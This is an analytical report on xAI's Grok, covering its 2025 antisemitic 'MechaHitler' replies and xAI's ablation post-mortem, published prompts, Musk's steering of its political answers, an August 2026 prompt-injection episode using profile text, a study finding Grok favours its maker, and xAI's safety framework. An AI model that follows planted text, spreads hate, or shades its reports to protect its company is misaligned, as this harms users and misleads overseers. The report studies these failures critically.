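- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, for cases that automated systems missed.

xAI didn't say who had made the change or how that person got past the review. Many people suspected Musk, partly because of the hour, as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* later recalled. Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, and the US government had resettled a group of white South Africans just days earlier. That is a motive and some timing. No public evidence shows that Musk made the edit or asked for it.

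### July 2025: from a rightward tilt to "MechaHitler"

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved @grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. xAI also added instructions to the published prompt for Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated". Most reports date this edit to the weekend of July 5 and 6, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dated it to Monday, July 7.

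Users noticed a difference immediately. Over the weekend, @grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". When someone in another thread asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, @grok answered "Yes" and named Jewish executives.

The worst replies came to light on July 8. @grok linked Jewish surnames to left-wing extremism. In a post that MS NOW described, it wrote approvingly that Adolf Hitler would "spot the pattern" and deal with "vile anti-white hate". It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and posted graphic sexual threats against a user. xAI disabled @grok that afternoon, and for a while the account could reply only with images.

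xAI's first explanations conflicted. A statement on the Grok account said that xAI had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, and that users' reports helped it "update the model where training could be improved". On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", meaning that users had baited it. In 2016, Twitter users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler less than a day after its release, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalled. But baiting can't explain the whole Grok episode, since Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some of @grok's Nazi references came without prompting.

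### xAI's post-mortem

Late on Friday, July 11, xAI apologized and published a technical account, which *Groks instructies* reproduces in full. The account first describes xAI's normal procedure, which is to test a new language model on its own, connect it to the @grok software, and then test the two together, including with simulated X users.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated what it called "an upstream code path", the software that gathers the instructions and posts for the language model to read. The update reactivated code that engineers had retired but not deleted, which added eleven old instructions to @grok's prompt. Several were harmless, such as to reply in the language of the post and to leave out links. Others were to be "maximally based" (internet slang for outspoken and unapologetic) and "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media.

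xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 and looked for the cause with ablation tests. In an ablation test, engineers remove one part of a system, run it again on the same inputs, and see whether the problem goes away. Here the parts were lines of text and the inputs were posts on X. xAI blamed three of the eleven lines:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
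- Grok should pick up the tone, context and language of a post and mirror them in its answer.
- Grok should answer as a person would and "keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines caused @grok to ignore its "core values" to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech. The company disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, just over sixteen hours after the update. It then deleted the added instructions, rebuilt the system, and reran the threads that had triggered the bad replies.

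Ablation is a sensible method, but its results depend on which combinations of lines the engineers test. Removing eleven lines one at a time takes eleven versions of the prompt, and each needs many runs because the model's answer to the same post varies. If one line causes the trouble, this will find it. If two lines have much the same effect, removing either one alone changes little, so the test can miss both. The instruction to be "maximally based" overlaps heavily with the one about not being afraid to offend, yet xAI blamed only the second. Testing every combination of the eleven lines would take 2,048 versions. xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" but didn't say how many, or how often the bad replies appeared with and without each line.

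### One reply, with and without the three lines

In early July 2025, floods in Texas killed children at a Christian summer camp. An apparent troll account on X, under the name Cindy Steinberg, called the dead children "future fascists". According to PolitiFact, @grok posted on July 8 that people "with surnames like 'Steinberg' (often Jewish) keep popping up in extreme ...".

The model generates a reply like this from a single block of text that contains the standing prompt, the eleven old instructions and the thread. The thread is full of angry people, so the line about tone makes an angry reply more likely than a neutral one. Under the third line, the reply must be engaging and can't simply restate the post, so it has to include new material, which the surname in the thread can supply. The model would normally be unlikely to comment on Jewish names because doing so is offensive, but the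 first line presents giving offense as a virtue.

Removing those three lines would not have changed the angry thread, the surname, or the model's instructions to be skeptical and to mention relevant news. The model would then most likely have briefly described the flood and condemned the post, perhaps warning that the account looked fake. This is a reconstruction, because xAI did not publish any of the answers from its reruns.

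NBC News came closer to a real comparison with Grok's answers about Hollywood. Before the July update, MS NOW reported, a Grok answer criticized "antisemitic myths" about "Jewish control" of the film industry. After the update, @grok gave the "Yes" answer about Jewish executives. The date of that second answer is a problem for xAI's explanation, because @grok posted it over the weekend and the old instructions did not go live until late on Monday night.

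### Testing the explanation

Two different pieces of text are easy to confuse here because both mention political correctness.

| | Edit to the public prompt | Code change that xAI blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Do "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims that are "well substantiated" | "Not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", plus the lines on tone and engagement |
| Location | The prompt file on GitHub | Retired code that added text to the prompt |
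| Start | July 5 to 7, depending on the report | About 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 |
| What xAI did | Removed it on the evening of July 8, then restored it within a week | Deleted it |
| What outsiders can check | The dated versions of the file | Nothing beyond xAI's own account |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, first guessed that the public edit had caused the problem. After xAI's post-mortem blamed the line about offending people, he searched the history of the prompts xAI had published on GitHub and found that the line had never been there.

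Some evidence supports xAI. The blogger Zvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that, by all reports, only the public @grok account went wrong, while the private Grok chatbot behaved normally. That suggests a cause specific to @grok, although the private chatbot wasn't replying inside hostile threads, which could also explain the difference. The old instructions also look authentic. The set retired in July contains the phrase "extremely skeptical", which *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* had highlighted when xAI first published its prompts in May. The most notorious replies appeared on July 8, within the sixteen hours.

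The weekend replies are the best evidence against blaming the code change, because @grok was already giving antisemitic answers before it. The new public instructions are an obvious possible cause. In the Hollywood thread, @grok wrote that the complaints were "substantiated by extensive critiques" and that "critics substantiate" the influence of Jewish executives. This wording may reflect an instruction that politically incorrect claims be "well substantiated", but it is weak evidence because Grok may use the word often anyway. Zvi also quoted a user who pointed to a larger prompt change about two days before the worst posts. That change removed cautions about trusting X posts and search results, which could have made @grok more likely to repeat what it found there.

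Others doubt that any prompt could be the full explanation. Willison cited the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a prompt tweak doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so even if the tweak unlocked the behavior, xAI must already have taken a looser approach to safety. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a likelier cause than one line in a prompt. He said that relying on the prompt to prevent hateful answers would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape", and that developers would normally use post-training or a filter.

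xAI maintained that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". On July 12, within a day of the post-mortem, Musk wrote something that is hard to square with that. He had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", he said, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The foundation model is the underlying language model. One can reconcile the two statements if xAI meant only that nobody had changed the model that week and Musk meant that it had bad tendencies all along. In that case, though, deleting eleven lines removed a trigger and left the tendencies in place.

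xAI's explanation is probably true but incomplete. The old instructions made @grok much worse on July 8, but the problem had already started by the weekend, and either change could have such an effect only because the model had weak resistance to this kind of material.

xAI's handling of the public line fits this reading. It removed the line on the evening of July 8, when it presumably didn't yet know the cause, and then brought it back. By July 15, Field, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, reported that the instruction had returned, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also described it as part of the prompt on GitHub. If the real culprit was the retired code, restoring the line was consistent. But some versions came back with a condition attached. Politically incorrect claims now had to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims",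 according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior*. Someone at xAI seems to have thought that the original wording was too loose.

Outsiders can confirm what @grok posted where screenshots or archived copies survive, and when xAI changed the files on GitHub. Screenshots can mislead, though, because they don't show invisible instructions that a user may have hidden in a post. Outsiders cannot confirm that the retired code existed in the form xAI described, that someone reactivated it by accident, that it went live at 11 p.m., or that the model stayed the same that week. An independent investigator with access to xAI's logs could probably settle most of these points in a day or two.

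### Whether the remedies worked

xAI made its three promises in May, so July was the first real test of them. The round-the-clock team did poorly. The bad instructions went live at 11 p.m., staff noticed the replies "on the morning of July 8", and xAI disabled @grok at 3:13 p.m. Even if staff noticed only just before noon, more than three hours passed before anyone turned the account off. The whole incident lasted several times as long as the one in May, which had ended within hours and which had prompted xAI to set up the team. In July the company said it had added further monitoring and "pre-release processes", but it gave no details.

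Publishing the prompts helped more. Reporters and researchers could read July's public edit while it was in use and argue about its effects, which they could not have done in May. The repository also worked as intended on July 15, when xAI changed Grok 4's prompt to stop the model from searching for Musk's opinions, and Willison linked to the exact edits the same day.

The repository has two weaknesses. It holds prompt files, but the assembled text the model receives can include material from elsewhere, as happened in July. xAI also updated it by hand. During the July weekend, a user quoted by Zvi observed that the published prompts hadn't changed even though @grok's answers had. Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would fix the delay, but to catch a repeat of the July code change, xAI would also have to publish the complete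 instructions the model receives.

The published prompt files have since fallen out of date. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the @grok account, a feature that explains posts on X, and the version of Grok that outside developers use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 3, 2026, gave the same list and dated the last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, also listed the latest change as about six months old and rated the project's responsiveness as "inactive".

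xAI released Grok 4.3 in April 2026. So either it ran that model on prompts that were at least four months old, or it wrote new ones and did not publish them. The second is much more likely, because developers usually revise their prompts for a new model. The company has since released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. No published check from after early June shows whether it has brought the repository up to date, so as of December 2026 nobody should assume that the files on GitHub match what Grok is running on.

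Most of xAI's rivals disclose less. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic and xAI published any system prompts for their deployed models. Anthropic's are also incomplete, since they leave out the descriptions of the tools its model can use, but Anthropic has kept adding prompts for new models. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. That overlooks xAI's old files, but it is a fair description of who still publishes new prompts.

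xAI did publish some newer prompts in July 2026, when it released the code of Grok Build, its tool for programmers. Willison (2026) found the main prompt there, in a release that consisted of a single upload with no record of earlier versions. One of the other prompts, for helper agents, included an instruction not to reveal its contents. Babuschkin had taken the opposite line in February 2025, when he wrote that xAI deliberately did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks of Grok.

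### August 2026: when users supplied the text

In August 2026, users discovered they could get @grok to repeat an account's profile text word for word. Some filled their profiles with false and violent statements about Musk, which @grok posted as public replies. The posts soon disappeared, and X banned some of the accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. xAI made no formal statement. The phrase "prompt-injection glitch" came from Grok's own replies, which are no better evidence than its May 2025 account of its prompt.

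Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the text as an instruction instead of assessing it. The August episode had nothing to do with employees' edits, so neither stricter review at xAI nor publishing every prompt on GitHub would have prevented it. A filter on outgoing replies might have prevented it. xAI had said after the July 2025 posts that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posts, so either the filter didn't cover this sort of statement or it failed to catch it.

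xAI had plenty of warning about the general weakness. In December 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described how attackers could manipulate Grok through text it reads, including users' names and locations. He had reported the problems to xAI and answered its questions for weeks, and the company closed every report as "Informational". Two months later, Willison called X "one of the most hostile environments I could imagine" for such attacks, because Grok 3 seemed to search posts for every answer and anyone can write a post.

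### Who has to ask permission

Of xAI's three promises, the one to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review matters most for Musk's control, and outsiders know the least about it. xAI didn't say who reviews changes, whether a reviewer can refuse one, or whether the rule covers edits that Musk makes or requests. No regulation at the time required xAI to keep the promise, according to the report in the AI Incident Database.

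On July 12, 2025, four days after Grok's worst antisemitic posts, Musk wrote that he had just spent hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt. Any employee who reviewed that work was reviewing someone who could fire them. xAI could call the May change "unauthorized" because whoever made it lacked permission. Musk doesn't need permission, so the same change would have been authorized if he had ordered it.

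## How Grok's answers were moved toward Musk's views

Musk openly wanted to change Grok's politics. In the summer of 2025 he replied on X to specific answers he called wrong and promised to fix them, and some of the fixes appeared in Grok's published prompts. Grok also favored him in other ways without any known order to do so. An answer that matches Musk's opinion could come from an instruction, from training or from chance. The evidence of deliberate steering is therefore strongest when Musk publicly promised a fix, xAI made a change and Grok then answered differently.

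### Complaints, promises and new answers

In mid-June 2025, a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband. Musk cited the attack as proof that "the far left is murderously violent". Fast Company (2025) reported that Grok wrote to several users that the evidence did not support this, sometimes adding that Musk was wrong. That month Grok also answered a question about political violence by saying that the right had been more violent than the left since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and added "Working on it", according to The New World.

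Musk also promised to retrain the model, which he said had learned from "far too much garbage". He asked X users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to Ha (2025), in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*. In early July, xAI took the quicker step of editing Grok's prompt on politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters tested the question about violence with that prompt, and Grok named the left.

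In July a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and wrote that he would fix it in the morning. The next day Grok gave an answer much closer to his own concerns about falling birth rates, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

| Question | Earlier answer | What happened next | Later answer |
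|---|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | June 2025: right-wing violence was "more frequent and deadly" | Musk objected, and xAI changed the prompt by July 6 | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| What is the biggest threat to Western civilization? | July 2025: "misinformation and disinformation" | Musk promised a fix by morning | Next day: "sub-replacement fertility rates" |
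| How many genders are there? | July 8, 2025: "potentially infinite" | xAI changed the prompt on July 11 | July 11: two, and the idea of more is "subjective fluff" |

The history is clearest for the question about violence. Musk complained about Grok's answer and promised a change, and xAI then edited a publicly available prompt. xAI also edited a prompt for the answers about gender, but Musk is not known to have complained about those. Brookings attributed Grok's political changes mainly to fine-tuning. However, the answer about Western civilization changed overnight, which is very little time for fine-tuning, so a new line in the prompt is the more likely explanation.

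Some changes in Grok's answers had no visible cause. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler said Grok 3 was making fringe arguments that earlier versions had not. Grok's reply to a reporter included the claim that xAI had taken steps, under Musk's direction, to make it "politically neutral", but its account of this is no more reliable than its account of its prompt in May.

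### The New York Times analysis

Single answers are weak evidence, but The New York Times published a more systematic test on September 2, 2025. Its reporters repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, through the API that outside developers use. They recreated older versions of the chatbot by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates from May 16 to mid-July. They then judged whether the answers had moved left or right.

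Under the July 11 prompt, more than half of the 41 answers (at least 21) had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third (about 14) had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quoted. That leaves at most about six that did not move.

Grok's answers shifted unevenly between May and July. Right after @grok's antisemitic posts on July 8, an update moved the answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. The July 11 prompt included an instruction to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media".

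The reporters also tested a version they called "Unprompted Grok", which xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices.

That conclusion is mostly right. Asking the same questions under different prompts isolates the prompts' effect well, and Musk had said in advance which way he wanted Grok to move. But he presumably did not want the leftward moves on abortion and discrimination. An instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify which opinions to give, so the model fills them in from its training, and xAI cannot fully predict the results. The Times recreated each version of Grok by changing the prompt, so its tests also reveal little about changes to Grok's weights during those months.

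### Why other tests disagree

Grok has come out left of center, close to neutral, or strongly Republican on different tests. The results differ in large part because the tests measure different things.

The Times measured changes in Grok's answers, but a model can move right and still be left of center. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied where models' answers fell on the political spectrum. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Hall reported in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that in late summer 2025, weeks after the July prompts, the raters judged Grok the most left-slanted of the major models.

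In one study, Brookings tested Grok on two political quizzes. On the Political Compass, which has 62 statements, Grok had moved noticeably right since an earlier test. On a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, it was still classified as an "establishment liberal". Both quizzes make a model choose from fixed answers, which few users ask it to do, and the wording of a few questions can determine which category it is placed in.

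Anthropic tested models for even-handedness by giving them pairs of prompts, one favoring a left-leaning view and the other a right-leaning view, and grading how evenly they treated the two. Grok 4 scored 96%, ahead of GPT-5's 89% and about level with two of Anthropic's own models, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. A model can do well on this test by helping both sides equally, even if it favors one side when asked for its own opinion.

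Measurements of Grok's politics also depend on who judges the answers and what counts as neutral. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios about matters such as unions and free healthcare. Three AI models scored the replies from -100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Grok averaged -7.8, while the other seven averaged between 25 and 39. Grok's average is not clearly different from zero, because its scores varied widely between scenarios. Their standard deviation was 30.8, which gives the average a standard error of about 6.9 points (30.8 divided by the square root of 20). But zero may be the wrong midpoint, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced sample reply 15.5. Measured from there, Grok is about 23 points to the right, well outside the uncertainty, although this midpoint depends on a single reply.

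Averages also hide differences between topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) classified 20.4% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers as liberal and 13.4% as conservative. The model leaned conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. More questions about the military would have moved its overall score to the right.

The results of the 2026 tests differ even more. In June the Washington Post found that 40% of Grok 4.3's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any of the other five models tested, but still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. In October the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for, without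 hedging, in each of nearly 500 American races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reported that Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%.

Convovo ran that test through the API. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose when asked the same question, although simple rewording got them to answer. Forcing a choice also turns a slight preference into a one-sided result, because a model that leans 55 to 45 toward Republicans in every race could pick the Republican every time.

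Wording probably isn't the whole explanation, though. PJ Media (2025) reported that in November 2025 users posted screenshots of Grok recommending Democrats on sample ballots in Virginia and New Jersey, and that some complained to Musk. Screenshots are a poor sample, but these show the opposite result on much the same task. Grok 4.7 has a new underlying model, which could account for some of the change. Search could account for more of it. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers to Convovo, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%.

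A move to the right would fit xAI's stated aims. In March 2026 Musk called Grok 4.20 "BASED" because it answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land. A spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. These statements show what the company wanted, but not which changes to the model, if any, produced the October answers.

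### Grokipedia and the politicians Musk backs

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, offers a more direct way to check whether Grok favors Musk. Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers biased. Its articles are public, and records of political spending show which candidates he has supported, so researchers can check whether the articles favor those candidates.

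*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. A program estimated from each sentence whether its writer seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In the February 2026 data, 89% of Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democratic ones. The more conservative a politician's voting record, the further right the biography shifted from Wikipedia to Grokipedia, while the most liberal politicians' biographies shifted left. One possible reason is that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters.

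They then looked at 27 Republicans in races where Musk's election spending group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000. Those biographies moved right by 0.172 on a scale from -1 to 1, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. That difference could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest extra shift for Musk's candidates, but the test does rule out one more than half as large as the shift for other Republicans.

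This evidence counts against personal favors but not against a general slant. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models, including Grok, judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. By their ratings, it particularly favors politicians on the economic right and treats socially liberal ones worse. This pattern fits Musk's politics better than a simple stretching of the political spectrum does.

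### Looking up Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release on July 9, 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying for an account and reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The displayed reasoning included a note that Grok had no personal opinions and that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

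Others found the same behavior on different topics. When the news agency AFP asked whether humans should colonize Mars, Grok began with Musk's latest posts, then gave his opinion as its main response, according to SpaceDaily. The Decoder reported that users also found Grok searching for his views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

Willison checked for a hidden instruction by getting Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, though the prompt did tell Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. He guessed that Grok relied on Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

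A small change of wording supports this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments instead of a one-word answer. If Grok had been ordered to consult Musk on controversial subjects, the order should have applied to both questions. When another user asked the "you" question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". In both "you" cases, Grok seems to have been looking for an identity it could take opinions from.

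xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. Asked what it thought, the company wrote, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A version of the prompt in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also told Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values", even when search results were about Grok.

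Probably nobody ordered the searches, but they gave Musk's posts an influence over Grok's answers that no other person's posts had. He could have changed what Grok told people about a war by posting about it that morning, without editing the prompt or even knowing about the effect. xAI's remedy was an instruction in the prompt, which leaves the tendency in the model's weights, so a developer who runs the model with a different prompt may not get the protection.

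### Praise for Musk, and tests of the 2026 models

In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, users found that Grok was praising Musk excessively. It ranked him above famous historical figures and called him "the world's top human". Musk blamed adversarial prompting, which means wording questions to trick a model into answers it would not normally give.

Users certainly do this, and many had an incentive to get the most absurd answer they could. But some of the praise came when people simply asked Grok to describe Musk or compare him with someone else. Repeating the questions with another billionaire's name would test whether their wording caused the praise. If Grok praised only Musk this way, that would point to something in the model or its instructions. The July fix told Grok not to borrow Musk's opinions, but it did not cover Grok's opinions about him.

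Nobody appears to have systematically repeated either the search test or the ranking test on the 2026 models and published the results. The closest substitute, *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), tested whether models are more lenient toward the companies that made them. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance, then gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories, with 25 different questions. Some questions asked how a story reflected on the company's chief executive, or whether the company's leadership should change. Other AI models scored how favorable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

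Some models respond more favorably about every company, and some scandals are worse than others, so a simple average would be misleading. Finke and Casper adjust for both statistically, so a company's score reflects only how much more favorably its own models treat it. Zero means no favoritism, and 1 is the theoretical maximum.

| Company | Favoritism toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
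| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear effect |

xAI's score was about four times OpenAI's. Grok 4.20 had the highest score of all 21 models, at 0.183, and Grok 4.3 and a coding model, Grok Build 0.1, both scored 0.130. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts on Israel and Gaza. Asked how a reader should change their dealings with xAI as a result, Grok 4.3 replied "No changes needed" and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper chose this as an unusually favorable answer, so it isn't typical.

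The study measured loyalty to the company, which overlaps with loyalty to Musk but isn't the same. It also doesn't show whether xAI intended the effect. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train its model to protect its reputation on purpose or by accident (for instance, by training on its own employees' writing), or that the model might develop the tendency by itself. Three other companies' models showed the same bias to a lesser degree, so a model can have it without an owner like Musk. Finke and Casper did not test Grok 4.5 or anything later.

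### What a prompt can change, and where Grok still disagrees

Prompt edits moved Grok's answers right, left and right again within about a week in July 2025, but they did not give Musk the reliable change he wanted. To get that, xAI has to retrain the model, which changes the default answers in every product, including the versions that businesses run with their own prompts.

Answers about transgender people may show this kind of deeper change. In early 2025, Grok contradicted Musk on the treatment of trans youth, according to The Independent. In the Washington Post's test in June 2026, Grok 4.3 gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, in line with Musk's public position, although it leaned left more often than right overall. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had intervened on that topic. That is plausible, but the test can't distinguish a change in training from a change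 in the prompt.

The left-leaning answers that remain probably come from Grok's training data. xAI trains Grok on much of the same public text that its rivals use, and Musk acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had partly trained Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If those models lean left, Grok would learn some of that lean from them.

Grok has often contradicted Musk directly. In February 2025 it told Fortune (2025) that "Elon Musk amplifies disinformation". In June, Musk called its answer on political violence "objectively false". When a user asked Grok to check his claim, it replied that it did not "fully agree" with him. *@Grok Is This True?* examined about 1.67 million requests, made between February and September 2025, for Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check posts on X. Posts from Republican-leaning accounts were rated inaccurate more often.

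Most of that evidence is from 2025. The Washington Post's results show that Grok 4.3 still often took positions to Musk's left a year after he promised to retrain Grok. There is less evidence about Grok 4.7, and it points the other way. But even in Convovo's test, Grok 4.7 was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, such as accusations of sexual harassment or Nazi sympathies.

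## The written safety framework and the tests behind it

Musk's most visible attempts to change Grok concern its politics, but xAI's safety framework covers rarer and worse outcomes, such as Grok helping someone make a nerve agent. One way a written framework can constrain an owner is by letting outsiders compare published limits with published test results. xAI has issued four main versions since February 2025, and the newest contains no numerical limits.

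### The Seoul promise and the first draft

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how the company would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve companies, including xAI, had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

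xAI (2025) met the Paris deadline with an eight-page draft on February 10. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover Grok 3, which came out a week later. It named several tests of dangerous knowledge but left the limits as "X%", each with an example figure. xAI never adopted those examples, but they show what it was considering. Grok 4, released five months later, exceeded all six of them.

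| Test | Draft's example limit | Human experts | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 61% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing lab protocols) | 50% | 79% | 76% |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in lab protocols) | 20% | 38% | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | No figure | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | No figure | 79% |

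The comparison is a little unfair to Grok 4 because xAI switched off the safeguards to measure the model's knowledge, while the draft's limits seem to have been meant for a model with safeguards on. Still, a company that had adopted these limits would have had to show that its safeguards brought all six scores within them.

xAI promised an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) put out the draft again with the date February 20 and the same promise, so the deadline was either May 10 or May 20. It missed both. The news report *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* cited The Midas Project, a watchdog group, which objected that the draft also failed to explain how xAI would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk. The Seoul commitments had asked for exactly that.

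### The dispute over Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card or a finished safety framework. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged. Competitors had lapses too, with Google publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late and OpenAI releasing GPT-4.1 without one. Marks acknowledged problems with other companies' practices but argued that they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found.

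Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI hadn't published the results. Hendrycks was in a position to know whether it had run the tests, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they were any good or what xAI would have done if the results had been bad.

### What the August 2025 framework required

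xAI (2025) published its finished *Risk Management Framework* on August 20, at least three months after its own deadline, together with a card for Grok 4. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control. On malicious use, it concentrates on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

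The framework is most specific about biological and chemical weapons. With help from outside experts, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, xAI looked for the steps where an attacker is most likely to get stuck. It listed planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, acquiring dangerous materials, understanding how to make a pathogen more harmful, and doing the laboratory work. Filters scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal, and someone outside xAI could test whether they work.

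xAI relied on governments to guard the secrets and materials needed for nuclear weapons. It reported that outside testers had found its models less capable at hacking than a human professional, so it relied on Grok's general training and instructions to refuse criminal requests.

The framework set two numerical limits, which xAI called its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. xAI dropped the draft's limits on knowledge, which made protection against misuse depend entirely on refusals. One argument for this is that a model that knows a lot of virology and reliably refuses to misuse it is more useful than an ignorant one. xAI also dropped proposed limits on whether a model valued gaining power, spreading copies of itself or avoiding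 correction.

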